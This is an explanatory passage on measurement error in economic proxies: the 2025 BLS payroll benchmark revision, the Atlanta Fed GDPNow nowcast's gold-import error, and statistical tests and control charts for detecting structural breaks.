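For unemployment insurance, nearly all US employers must tell a state agency each quarter how many people they employ. These records cover about 97% of payroll jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) fills in the rest from sources such as the Railroad Retirement Board. The first-quarter counts are ready by late summer, when BLS publishes a preliminary estimate of the gap between its March survey estimate and the count, without changing any official figures. The following February, it publishes the final gap and replaces the March estimate with the count.

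For March 2025, the preliminary gap was −911,000 and the final gap was −862,000. If BLS had corrected only that month, its figures would have shown a loss of 862,000 jobs between February and March. BLS therefore phases in the correction from the previous benchmark, March 2024, increasing it each month by one twelfth of the gap, or about 72,000 jobs. BLS describes this "wedge-back" procedure in *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025), and the Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) gives the fraction applied to each month.

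| Month | Share of the gap | Correction to the estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | none | 0 |
| April 2024 | 1/12 | −72,000 |
| May 2024 | 2/12 | −144,000 |
| September 2024 | 6/12 | −431,000 |
| February 2025 | 11/12 | −790,000 |
| March 2025 | 12/12 | −862,000 |

The correction lowers each month's employment level by 72,000 more than the previous month's, so it lowers each month's job growth by 72,000. Growth over the year had averaged 146,500 jobs a month, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Today's BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* (2025). The final correction reduced that average to about 75,000. For the months after March 2025, BLS applied the survey's growth rates to the lower starting level and added new birth-death forecasts.

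Spreading the gap this way assumes that the error grew by the same amount every month, which a single gap in March cannot confirm. Suppose the whole error arose in October 2024, perhaps because hiring stopped suddenly at businesses outside the survey. BLS would still have cut September's estimate by 431,000 jobs, though it needed no correction, and would have cut October's by 503,000 instead of the 862,000 needed. The published history would show a year of slow growth instead of a sudden stop. Decker quotes a BLS researcher, Robertson, who called the assumption "almost certainly wrong" in 2021.

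BLS avoids the problem in its figures for individual states. It replaced the state estimates for every month from April 2024 to September 2025 with counts from tax records (Lee and Todd 2026, *Revisions in State Establishment-based Employment Estimates Effective January 2026*). This keeps the timing of changes in the tax records, but the records and the survey have different seasonal patterns, so BLS must seasonally adjust each separately and then join the two series.

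### Why the adjusted figure is 898,000

News reports often gave a different number for the revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the March 2025 revision at −862,000 jobs before seasonal adjustment and −898,000 after.

Payrolls vary widely with the seasons. In January 2026 they fell by about 2.6 million, mostly because employment falls every January, and BLS initially reported a seasonally adjusted gain of 130,000. At each benchmark, BLS also re-estimates the seasonal pattern for the past five years. The revision to the seasonally adjusted figure therefore combines the correction from the tax records with a new estimate of the normal seasonal effect for March.

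A rough calculation separates the two. In March 2024, the adjusted level was about 0.6% above the raw one. At the same ratio, a raw cut of 862,000 becomes an adjusted cut of 867,000, which leaves about 31,000 for the new seasonal pattern. The year before, the adjusted cut was smaller than the raw one, at 589,000 compared with 598,000. The raw figure is the better measure of the error in the survey and the birth-death model.

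The new seasonal pattern also explains why the revisions to seasonally adjusted job growth differ from month to month. BLS cut growth by 159,000 for January 2025, but by only 60,000 for February and 53,000 for March.

### How unusual the gap was

| March of | Preliminary gap | Final gap | Final gap as a share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −0.4% |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −0.5% |
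| 2026 | −79,000 | due February 2027 | |

Over the ten years before 2025, final revisions averaged 0.2% in either direction, or about 231,000 jobs. The March 2025 revision was nearly four times as large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) gives 0.3% as the largest revision in that ten-year period, although the agency's table lists 0.4% for 2024.

The 2025 revision looks less extreme when compared with earlier ones. Cleveland Fed economists found that most revisions since 1980 were within 0.5% in either direction, which puts 2025 just outside the usual range. They tested for a structural break and found none. They also found that past revisions help to predict later ones, just as past errors in Google Flu Trends helped to predict later errors. Eight of the ten revisions before 2025 were downward.

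The unemployment rate has no such record of errors because it comes from a separate survey of households, and no complete count of unemployed people exists to check it against. Decker points out that the lack of benchmark revisions therefore doesn't show that the rate is more accurate than the payroll figures.

Critics can also use an agency's published errors against it. In August 2025, President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, alleging that the agency had "rigged" its data and pointing to large revisions, including the preliminary gap for 2024. Trump offered no evidence of manipulation, according to the American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026).

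### What caused it

BLS's early research pointed to two main causes of the gap between the survey and the tax records (*Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*, 2025). Businesses had reported more workers to the survey than they reported for tax purposes, which BLS calls response error. Businesses that did not reply to the survey also had weaker employment in the tax records than those that did, which is nonresponse error.

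Decker's analysis of the final private-sector figures fits this. He compared the birth-death model's forecasts with the values that BLS later calculated from tax records, and found that the model accounted for only 14% of the gap. The rest was mostly response and nonresponse error, which his method cannot separate. In the large revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, the model had accounted for an average of 82% of the gap.

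The 14% makes the model look better than it was for most of that year. In February 2025, BLS replaced its forecasts for April to October 2024 with improved ones, which reduced the eventual gap by about 200,000 jobs. Without the replacement, the gap would have been close to 1.1 million jobs and the model's share roughly 30%.

Replies to the payroll survey have dropped markedly as a share of the whole sample. The Cleveland Fed reports that more than 93% of businesses have replied by the third monthly estimate, but as Decker explains, collection rates of this kind cover only businesses that are actively taking part and leave out those that refused or stopped answering months ago. Fewer replies make the estimates noisier, but they bias them only if the missing businesses are growing at a different rate from those that reply. BLS's early research suggests that this happened here.

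The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, suggested in September 2025 that the sample had become less representative, perhaps because immigration and business creation had slowed. Decker's later breakdown makes it unlikely that business creation was the main cause. Slower immigration could help explain weak job growth, but it does not by itself explain why businesses reported different numbers to BLS and the tax authorities.

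### Did the new model work?

With its estimates for January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) permanently changed its birth-death model, which forecasts net job creation at new and closing businesses. The old version projected forward the usual seasonal pattern in tax records that ended at least nine months earlier. It did well in ordinary times but badly when the trend changed. The new version, described on the BLS page *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions*, estimates from past data how net job creation at new and closing businesses moves with growth at the surveyed ones. It then applies that relationship to the current month's survey growth, so the forecast falls when the surveyed businesses slow down. BLS had already used this version during the pandemic and again for the improved 2024 forecasts.

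Decker warns that this may amplify random noise in the survey. It could also amplify bias. If the businesses that reply are growing faster than the rest, the model will now tend to overestimate job creation at new businesses as well.

The next gap, for March 2026, was much smaller. BLS put it at −79,000 jobs in *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026). The American Action Forum, another think tank, says the new method probably helped, but adds that employment is easier to estimate when businesses are doing little hiring or firing.

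The change to the model can account for only a small part of the improvement. The model's errors made up about 14% of the 2025 gap, or some 120,000 jobs, so a perfect model would still have left a gap of around 740,000. The change did not address response and nonresponse error, which must have shrunk or cancelled out for other reasons.

The industry figures suggest that the national gap for 2026 was small largely because errors in different industries cancelled out. In the preliminary figures for 2025, BLS had overestimated employment in nearly every industry. Ignoring signs, the industry gaps for that year add up to 932,000, almost the same as the total gap of 911,000. For 2026, the eight industry gaps that the American Action Forum lists alone add up to 787,000, including −154,600 in retail and +135,100 in transportation and warehousing. The same sum for 2023, when the total revision was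 a modest −187,000, is 729,000. Industry errors were thus about as large in 2026 as in an ordinary year, while in 2025 they were unusual because nearly all were in the same direction. State errors also largely cancelled out in March 2026. Ignoring signs, state gaps averaged 0.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), while the national gap was about 0.05%.

The change to the birth-death model may still have helped despite these figures, because a better model might remove part of an error that many industries share. BLS could check by running the old model on the same twelve months and comparing both sets of forecasts with the business births and deaths in the tax records. It got the figure of about 200,000 jobs from a similar comparison for the previous year.

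### Errors in the tax records

BLS describes each gap as the difference between two counts that both contain errors. The 2024 gap shrank by 220,000 between the preliminary and final announcements. The survey estimate for March 2024 did not change in that time, so the change came from the benchmark data. According to Decker, BLS revises each year's first-quarter tax counts four times. If the 2026 gap changes by up to 220,000, the final figure could be anywhere from −299,000 to +141,000.

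Sometimes BLS decides that the tax records are wrong and overrides them. In 2022, it found that some providers of services for elderly and disabled people had misreported their employment, and used its own estimate for that industry, which was about 83,000 jobs higher than the tax records. The national revision that year was +506,000, and would have been about +423,000 without this decision. In early 2025, the records showed a jump in employment at taxi and limousine companies in New York. Lee and Todd report that BLS left the extra jobs out of its benchmark until it could investigate.

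Other corrections move jobs between categories without changing the total. In 2024, BLS discovered that about 50,000 jobs recorded under computer manufacturing belonged under corporate head offices. The mistake dated from 2005, so BLS spread the correction in a straight line over 231 months.

### The cost of waiting

If the 2025 gap began to build in April 2024, BLS first measured it 17 months later and corrected its official figures after 22 months. The monthly data were unlikely to reveal the problem sooner because the average monthly error was only 72,000, and employment has to change by about 122,000 in a month for BLS to consider the change statistically significant.

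The tax counts come out every quarter, and outsiders often use them to estimate the coming revision. Decker notes that these estimates have reportedly been accurate in recent years. BLS has considered benchmarking every quarter, which it estimated in 2015 would cost $7.5 million a year. Two years later, Loewenstein and Dey proposed a method that generally made the payroll estimates more accurate in their tests. But in 2021 BLS stopped the research, citing "numerous critical issues" with every method it had tried. The tax counts are thought to be less reliable for later quarters than for the first, and their seasonal patterns differ from the survey's, so frequent corrections could add errors to sound estimates. Decker suggests a compromise in which BLS would use the gap between the survey and the tax counts each quarter to adjust its monthly estimates partway toward the counts.

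## How a GDP nowcast's error was found before the official figure

The Atlanta Fed's estimate of US economic growth went wrong on February 28, 2025. Within a week, the economist who runs it confirmed one of the two main faults by comparing the estimate with other data, almost eight weeks before the official figure came out. BLS, by contrast, has to wait for tax records to learn how far off its payroll estimates were.

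### How a nowcast works

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after the quarter ends. A nowcast is an estimate of that figure from monthly data released before it. The Atlanta Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, publishes a nowcast called GDPNow. The target is growth in real GDP, the nowcast is the proxy, and BEA's first estimate is the benchmark. All growth rates below are annualised, meaning they show how much GDP would grow in a year at the quarter's pace.

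According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page, the model forecasts 13 parts of GDP separately and adds them up. It uses bridge equations, regressions that link monthly data to a quarterly figure, such as monthly construction spending to investment in buildings. The model forecasts any monthly data that are not out yet. Some parts of GDP are hard to predict this way, so the model also forecasts them from past quarterly figures alone and takes a weighted average of the two results. The weights depend on past accuracy and generally shift towards the monthly data as more of them arrive, according to TABE's webinar slides *The Atlanta Feds GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021). If the monthly data imply that trade will subtract 4 points from growth and the quarterly history implies no effect, a 60% weight on the monthly data means the model forecasts that trade will subtract 2.4 points.

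A sudden drop in the nowcast is weak evidence of a fault, because the estimate can move by a percentage point or more in a few days. The Atlanta Fed's list of updates (2026) shows that the nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2026 fell from 2.9% on November 25 to 1.9% two days later, after new trade data. It rose to 3.1% on December 1, after reports on manufacturing and construction, and fell to 1.8% on December 4, after the jobs report.

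The Atlanta Fed makes no judgemental adjustments to its nowcast. Its policy is also not to change the code between the first nowcast of a quarter and BEA's first estimate, so nobody can tune the model towards a number they find more believable.

### The gold imports of early 2025

On February 28, 2025, the nowcast for the first quarter fell to −1.5%, from 2.3% the week before, according to Pendered's *GDPNow*, an article for the Atlanta Fed. It fell because an early report on January's trade showed a surge in imports. Calculated Risk's *A Comment on GDPNow* (2025), a blog post from the following Monday, quotes the Atlanta Fed's breakdown, in which the contribution of net exports (exports minus imports) fell from −0.41 to −3.70 points. That drop accounts for 3.3 of the 3.8 points lost.

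Imports do not in themselves reduce GDP, which measures domestic production. Klein (2025), in *The Atlanta Fed's Nowcast Is Broken (For Now)*, sets out the usual formula:

GDP = consumption + fixed investment + change in inventories + exports − imports

Spending includes spending on foreign goods, so statisticians subtract imports to cancel them out. If a shop imports a $1,000 television, inventories and imports both rise by $1,000, and GDP stays the same. But if an investor moves $1,000 of gold from a vault in London to one in New York, BEA does not count the gold as consumption or investment. There is nothing to cancel, so BEA leaves the gold out of imports too. GDPNow subtracted it anyway and calculated a $1,000 fall in US production that had not happened.

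The definitions of the proxy and the target had therefore differed all along. The difference mattered little while gold imports were typically $1 billion to $4 billion a month. Then owners began moving gold into the United States ahead of possible tariffs. Patrick Higgins, the Atlanta Fed economist who created GDPNow, reports in *The Switch* that imports of gold bars rose from $2.08 billion in November 2024 to $28.69 billion in January 2025, then fell to $22.96 billion in February.

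The full trade report came out on March 6 and showed how much of the import surge was gold. From that day, Higgins calculated a second version of the nowcast that excluded gold from imports and exports, alongside the original. *Statement from Pat Higgins on Gold Impact to GDPNow Forecast*, by the blogger Mish, reproduces his explanation. Higgins had changed the code mid-quarter only once before, in the spring of 2020, to stop the model from discarding the pandemic's steep declines as outliers.

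News items such as investingLive's *Atlanta FedGDPNow moves to -2.8% from -3.7% last* (2025) and *Atlanta Fed introduces new GDP estimation model adjusted for gold trade* reported both figures as they changed.

| Date in 2025 | Original model | Gold-adjusted model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | −1.5% | | |
| March 6 | −2.4% | −0.4% | 2.0 |
| March 7 | −1.6% | 0.4% | 2.0 |
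| April 1 | −3.7% | −1.4% | 2.3 |
| April 3 | −2.8% | −0.8% | 2.0 |
| April 17 | −2.2% | −0.1% | 2.1 |
| April 29 (final) | −2.7% | −1.5% | 1.2 |

Both versions used the same data except for gold, so they rose and fell together, and the difference between them shows the effect of gold. Gold explained only part of the original decline, because the nowcast without it had still dropped from 2.3% to −0.4% by March 6. The difference narrowed at the end of April, probably because gold imports had fallen in March.

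Higgins also tested the repair by comparing the two versions. He extended the adjusted version back to February 26, before the January trade data came out, and it gave almost the same estimate as the original. The adjustment therefore made little difference in ordinary conditions, as it should. Anyone can still compare the two GDPNow series, whereas Google replaced Flu Trends' published history with a new model's estimates.

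The drawback was that for almost two months the Atlanta Fed kept a headline number that its own economist had reason to think was wrong. Mish objected that there was "little reason posting numbers known to be wrong". But a forecaster who is allowed to drop a bad number mid-quarter could also drop one because it is unwelcome. Publishing both the original and the corrected number avoids that problem.

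The adjusted model replaced the original on April 30. Higgins did not want to wait for gold imports to return to normal, because the original would then have erred in the other direction. It would have counted the fall in gold imports as a fall in imports of ordinary goods and overestimated second-quarter growth. By early May, the original model's forecast for that quarter was higher than the adjusted model's.

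### What each cross-check could show

Other forecasters disagreed with GDPNow from the start. Calculated Risk's *Q1 GDP Tracking* (2025) lists mid-March estimates of 1.9% from Bank of America and 1.3% from Goldman Sachs. In mid-April the New York Fed's model was at about 2.6%, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025), while the gold-adjusted GDPNow was at −0.1%. This disagreement was a good reason to look for a fault, but it did not establish which model was wrong. Forecasters use many of the same data releases, so forecasts that agree are not independent evidence. BEA's first estimate was −0.3%. The New York Fed's mid-April figure missed that by 2.9 points, the original GDPNow's by 1.9 and the adjusted GDPNow's by 0.2.

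Comparing the parts of the forecasts was more useful than comparing the totals. The Atlanta Fed publishes its forecast for each part of GDP, so outsiders could see at once that the drop on February 28 came from trade, and Calculated Risk was already blaming gold on March 3. Econbrowser's *Nowcasts accounting for Gold Imports* replaced GDPNow's estimate of the effect of imports with Goldman's estimate and got growth of 0.55%. That was about a percentage point higher than Higgins's adjusted figure for March 6, so although this method located the error, it gave only a rough measure of its size.

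Swiss customs data gave the earliest direct sign of the gold shipments. Much of the metal went from London to Switzerland, where refiners recast it into bars that the New York market accepts. Switzerland exported $17.2 billion of gold to the United States in January 2025 and another $14.8 billion the following month. A year earlier, neither month's total had reached $400 million. Switzerland often publishes these figures a week to ten days before the early US trade report, so Higgins could have learned of the shipments from them before the nowcast fell. The figures showed that a lot of gold was on its way, but not its share of total US imports. The January figure is only about half of the $32.6 billion of gold imports that the US authorities later reported.

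Higgins did not put the Swiss figures into the model, because they came from outside the US government and the early US report does not separate gold from other industrial supplies. The adjusted model instead excludes that report's figures for industrial supplies and uses the full report when it comes out. This keeps gold out but also delays information about imports of other industrial materials.

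The strongest evidence was a second official measure of gold imports. The full trade report, released at 8:30 a.m., contains a measure that has not exceeded $4 billion in any month since 2020. It leaves out most gold bars, which customs statistics classify as "finished metal shapes". At 10:00 BEA published another measure that reclassifies these bars as gold, and it averaged $29.1 billion in January and February. Higgins admits that he had trouble finding the surge at first. A cross-check can give false reassurance if the second measure omits the same data as the first. A reader of Econbrowser, looking at the 8:30 measure, asked why gold mattered when it made up less than 2% of the increase in imports.

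The 10:00 measure also made it possible to calculate the size of the error. If gold imports stayed at $29.1 billion in March, they would be $22.2 billion a month above their average for the previous quarter:

12 × $22.2 billion ≈ $266 billion a year

US GDP is about $30 trillion, so this is 0.9% of GDP. A 0.9% change within a quarter is about 3.6 points at an annual rate. The two versions of the model differed by only a little more than half of that, because the original model implicitly forecast less gold in March and did not give full weight to the monthly trade data.

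The last check concerned inventories rather than gold. Users had asked Higgins whether GDPNow was underestimating inventories, since the country was also importing many more ordinary goods, which had to be stored somewhere. He had no direct data for industries that hold just over 20% of all inventories, so he compared the model's implied growth in goods output with growth in manufacturing production, which the Federal Reserve measures separately. From 1972 to 2024 the two had a correlation of 0.76. The original model's estimate fell well below the range that should contain 95% of quarters, and the adjusted model's estimate fell just inside the lower edge.

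Higgins wrote that the adjusted forecast might therefore still be a little too pessimistic. He was right, but the comparison was only weak evidence. A correlation of 0.76 means that manufacturing accounts for 58% of the variation in goods output, and one quarter in twenty should fall outside the range by chance. The comparison also couldn't show which part of the forecast was wrong.

### What the repair fixed

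BEA's first estimate of −0.3% came out on April 30. The original model's final nowcast had been 2.4 points too low and the adjusted one's 1.2 points too low, so removing gold had halved the error. The largest remaining fault was in inventories, as Higgins explains in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*. Both versions predicted that inventories would add 0.30 points to growth, and BEA reported 2.25. Separating inventories from everything else gives the following, in percentage points:

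| | Original model | Adjusted model | BEA's first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.25 |
| Everything else | −3.00 | −1.80 | −2.55 |
| GDP growth | −2.7 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The inventory error, at 1.95 points, was larger than the adjusted model's total error because the model's other forecasts were too high by a combined 0.75 points, which offset part of the inventory error. Excluding inventories, the original model was closer to BEA's figure because its mistake about gold offset other mistakes. Removing gold was still correct, since BEA leaves it out, but a smaller total error alone would not have proved that.

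Ordinary imports did surge, and even without gold, net exports took 4.83 points off growth in BEA's estimate, more than the 3.70 points that had caused alarm on February 28. Klein had correctly identified the gold problem in early March, but he also expected any large fall in output to come from weak spending and investment. Instead, consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at a solid 3.0%.

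Those imports should have appeared in inventories or in spending, just as the television did. GDPNow received the import data but not all of the matching inventory data. On April 17, the adjusted nowcast was within 0.2 points of the official figure. On April 29, new data, including another bad trade report, pushed the final adjusted nowcast down to −1.5%, as Mish notes in *The Final GDPNow GDP Forecast for 2025 Q1 is -1.5 Percent*. The new data made the estimate worse, probably because they covered imports better than the matching inventories.

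Cross-checks on published data could not have fully predicted the missing inventory, because part of it came from an adjustment that BEA's staff had not yet announced. They had raised the March figure by their own judgement to allow for the imports, without saying by how much. When Higgins put BEA's March figures for wholesale inventories into his model, the forecast rose by 0.84 points, which would have brought the final nowcast to about −0.7%. The *Wall Street Journal* cited an estimate of 1.2 points for the whole adjustment.

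BEA later revised the benchmark. Its *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) gives a first-quarter figure of −0.6%, and the St. Louis Fed's FRED database page *Real Gross Domestic Product* still showed that figure in June 2026. BEA reopened the quarter for revision in its annual update that September. Measured against −0.6%, the final errors are 2.1 and 0.9 points.

BEA's revisions to GDP growth can be as large as a typical nowcasting error. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% within a month. GDPNow's June 25 estimate of 2.5% for the second quarter of 2026 was 1.0 point above BEA's first figure but only 0.3 points above the one BEA published in September.

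### A slow loss of accuracy

Gold caused a sudden error with a clear date and direction and a single source. GDPNow may also have become less accurate gradually since the pandemic. Higgins calculates that its final nowcasts missed BEA's first estimate by an average of 0.65 percentage points from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2025, compared with 0.51 points from 2014 to 2019. Before the pandemic, nowcasts made 80 days ahead were about as accurate as those made 20 days ahead have been since 2021. From 2011 to mid-2025, a period that includes the pandemic and earlier versions of the model, the average final error was 0.77 points.

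The 0.65 average uses the adjusted model's error for the first quarter of 2025. Using the original model's error would raise it to about 0.72 and increase the apparent deterioration by half. Gold does not explain the rest of the deterioration, because the average is still about 0.62 when that quarter is left out.

The increase from 0.51 to 0.65 could easily be luck. The averages cover only 23 and 17 quarters, and if the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three. Even someone who knew the old average exactly would need roughly 14 years of quarterly errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The original model's miss of 2.4 points was nearly four times the typical spread of errors before the pandemic, so it stood out in a single quarter. Economists' formal tests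 for a decline in forecast accuracy, covered in the next section, are limited by the same shortage of data.

Comparing GDPNow with other forecasters helps here, though it could not with gold. Before the pandemic, professional forecasters were generally a little more accurate than GDPNow two and a half months ahead. Since 2021 they have been slightly less accurate than GDPNow. If GDPNow alone had deteriorated, it should have fallen further behind, so a likelier explanation is that the economy became harder for everyone to predict. Higgins points to government stimulus and disrupted supply chains.

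Disagreement among forecasters can also indicate how large an error to expect, though not who is wrong. In a regression on past surveys, Higgins found that nowcasts made 80 days ahead were 0.92 points less accurate when forecasters disagreed as widely as in spring 2025 than when disagreement was at its 2014–19 average. For the second quarter of 2025, he estimated the uncertainty from errors since 2021. The range with a 70% chance of containing the result included both a contraction and fairly strong growth. That September, BEA reported growth of 3.8%.

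## Statistical tests for a change in the relation

Higgins could trace GDPNow's error to gold because the model forecasts each part of GDP separately. Many proxies can't be broken down this way. The support company, for example, has only its monthly ratings and audits, and has to judge from them whether the relation between the two has changed. When the parameters of such a relation change at some date, statisticians call it a structural break, and they have been developing tests for it since the 1950s.

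### Tests on past data

Suppose the company moved its survey to a pop-up a year ago and wants to know whether the line linking the rating to the solved share changed at that point. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for this situation, in which the analyst can name the date in advance. The analyst fits one line to all the months, then separate lines to the months before and after the move. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the remaining noise:

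F = [(R − R₁ − R₂) / k] / [(R₁ + R₂) / (n − 2k)]

R is the sum of the squared misses around the single line, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. *n* is the number of months, and *k* is the number of coefficients in each line, here two (*a* and *b*). Suppose that with 24 monthly audits, R is 1,770 and R₁ + R₂ is 420. Then F is (1,350 / 2) / (420 / 20), or about 32. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 3.5 only 5% of the time, so the company can conclude that the line changed. It also gets an estimate of *a* and *b* for each period.

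The date of the change is usually unknown. The largest-F test, which Donald Andrews gave a rigorous basis in 1993, calculates Chow's F for every date in roughly the middle 70% of the data and keeps the highest value. The highest of many values is more likely to be large by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. *Lectures on Structural Change* (Zivot, 2003) reports that it rises from 3.84 to 8.85 for a single coefficient. The analyst supplies only the data and gets both a test result and an estimated date, which is the one with the highest F.

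Zivot ran both tests on simulated data, using 200 observations from a line with a slope of 1. He changed one thing after observation 100 in every run except the one in the last row, where the slope drifted by small random steps throughout.

| What changed | Chow's F at the true date | Chow's F at observation 50 | Largest F | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.9 | not significant |
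| Level | 377 | 13 | 377 | 101 |
| Slope | 374 | 11 | 374 | 101 |
| Noise halved | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | not significant |
| Slope drifted | 80 (at observation 100) | 4.1 | 113 | 77 |

Chow's test was much weaker when the guessed date was wrong, although changes this large were still significant. Neither test detected the change in noise, because the line stayed the same. When the slope drifted, the largest-F test gave a precise break date even though there was no break.

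Neither statistic shows whether the level or the slope changed. Bruce Hansen's 1992 tests produce a separate statistic for each coefficient, with a 5% threshold of 0.47. When Zivot changed the level, the statistic was 13.2 for the level and 0.2 for the slope. When he changed the slope, the slope's statistic was 5.1, but the level's also slightly exceeded the threshold, at 0.6. The tests do not estimate when a change occurred.

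Zivot also tested monthly exchange rates between the dollar and the Deutschmark. A forward rate is a price agreed today for exchanging currencies later, so economists have used it as a proxy for the future exchange rate. The gap between the forward rate and the current rate began to behave differently around May 1989, but Zivot found no significant break in the relation between that gap and later exchange-rate movements. The proxy could have changed while its link to the target held, or the test could have missed a break, because exchange rates are so noisy that even a substantial change in the link would be hard to detect.

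A relation can break more than once. If the company's solved share falls to 55% for a year and then recovers, a test for one break compares two periods that both contain good months, and may find little difference. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard method for finding several breaks. The analyst sets a maximum number of breaks and a minimum length for each period. For each number of breaks, the method finds the dates that leave the smallest total of squared misses, then tests whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance would. It produces the number of breaks, a range of plausible dates for each, and a separate fitted line for each period. Each period needs enough data to fit a line, so the method works best on long histories.

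The CUSUM test of Brown, Durbin and Evans (1975) requires neither a date nor a number of breaks. It applies the running total from the outbreak charts to a model's forecast errors. Each month, the analyst fits the line to all earlier months, forecasts the current one, and divides the miss by the size of miss to expect. In a stable relation the misses, *w*, mostly cancel out. After a change in level they tend to have the same sign, and their total grows. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, give the limit for a 5% false-alarm rate over a history of *T* months, where σ is the standard deviation of the misses:

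|w₁ + w₂ + … + w_t| > 0.947 × σ√T × (1 + 2t/T)

With 100 months of data, the limit starts at about 9.5 standard deviations and rises to 28 by the last month. The test produces a chart and a yes-or-no result.

This test mainly detects changes in level. Suppose the slope changes but the old and new lines cross at the usual rating. The misses are then positive above that rating and negative below it, so they cancel out when added up. Otto and Breitung solve this by also adding up the misses multiplied by the proxy's value, a total that grows when the slope changes.

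### Why repeating a test fails

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the company ran 20 independent tests on a relation that never changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Monthly tests on a growing set of audits are not independent, since each reuses nearly all the data from the last, so the chance rises more slowly. For the simplest test of whether an average has moved, it reaches about 25% after 20 equally spaced tests. It keeps rising with further tests, and *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) points out that anyone who repeats a one-off test with every new observation is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

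After *n* months of noise, the total of the misses is typically about √*n* standard deviations from zero. A one-off test sets its limit at a fixed multiple of that, such as 1.96 × √*n*. Noise alone will eventually push the total past any such limit, so a limit meant to last indefinitely has to widen slightly faster than √*n*.

Chu and colleagues provide such a limit. The company first fits its line to *m* months in which it is confident that the relation was stable. It then adds up the misses from later months and raises an alarm when the total, in either direction, exceeds

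σ√m × √(r × (ln r − ln α²))

where *r* is the number of months so far, including the first *m*, divided by *m*, and α is the false-alarm rate. With α at 5% and two years of stable audits, the limit is 12 standard deviations when monitoring begins, 18 after two more years and 30 after eight. The 5% covers the whole future of the monitoring, however often the company looks. It is an approximation that improves as *m* grows, whereas the confidence sequences in the next section can give exact guarantees with small samples.

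This protection makes the alarm slow. If the solved share falls from 70% to 65% just as monitoring starts, the first audit results are about 1.1 standard deviations below the company's line. The gaps then shrink because the company keeps refitting the line and the new audits pull it down, and their total takes about two years to cross the limit.

A later break takes even longer to detect. By then the limit has widened, and the total includes many old misses that are only noise. Otto and Breitung therefore start from the latest month and add up the misses backwards:

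B_t = (w_T + w_(T−1) + … + w_t) / (σ√T)

They calculate this for every starting month *t* and compare it with 0.947 × (1 + 2 × the share of the history included in the sum). Suppose a break ten months ago in a 100-month history produces misses averaging two standard deviations. These misses add about 20 to the ordinary total, which will probably stay below its limit of 28. Added up backwards, the same ten misses still sum to about 20, but the limit is only about 11.

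In simulations with 200 observations and a level shift of 0.8 standard deviations, when the break came 90% of the way through the data, the ordinary CUSUM detected it in 6% of runs, barely above its false-alarm rate of 4%. The backward version detected it in 56% of runs and the largest-F test in 47%. The ordinary CUSUM did best when the break came 10% of the way through, detecting it in 74% of runs, compared with 54% for the backward version.

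To monitor new data, Otto and Breitung recalculate the backward sum each time an observation arrives, using higher limits to allow for the extra comparisons. The table gives average detection delays when the same 0.8 shift follows 200 stable observations.

| Observations monitored before the break | Delay with Chu and colleagues' limit | Delay with repeated backward sums |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 28 |
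| 200 | 80 | 34 |
| 600 | 112 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 137 | 81 |

Some of the difference arises because the older method was more conservative than intended. Its false-alarm rate was 2.2%, compared with 3.8% for the new one. When Otto and Breitung applied both to daily US COVID-19 cases, the repeated backward sums detected the rises of June and September 2020 between 2 and 16 days earlier. With monthly audits, however, a delay of 28 observations would last more than two years, and 200 stable observations would take nearly 17 years to collect.

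### A worked alarm

An older method from the British statistician E. S. Page is simpler and faster, but it accepts that false alarms will happen and controls only how often. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Here *z* is the gap divided by its standard deviation, and *S* starts at zero:

S = max(0, S + z − 0.5), with an alarm when S exceeds 5

Subtracting 0.5 each month pulls the total down when nothing has changed. Resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative prevents a run of good months from hiding a later decline. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that the best amount to subtract is half the shift one wants to detect. For a shift of that size, no other chart with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter detection delay. Subtracting 0.5 is therefore best for a shift of one standard deviation.

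The audit results in the table are invented. The rating always implies that 70% of problems were solved, but the true share falls to 65% at the start of month 4. The solved share measured by an audit of 100 conversations has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so *z* is (70 − audited share) / 4.6.

| Month | Solved share in the audit | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | −0.43 | 0 |
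| 2 | 66% | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 71% | −0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 61% | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| 7 | 69% | 0.22 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 62% | 1.74 | 3.37 |
| 9 | 66% | 0.87 | 3.74 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.09 | 4.33 |
| 11 | 68% | 0.43 | 4.26 |
| 12 | 63% | 1.52 | 5.28 (alarm) |

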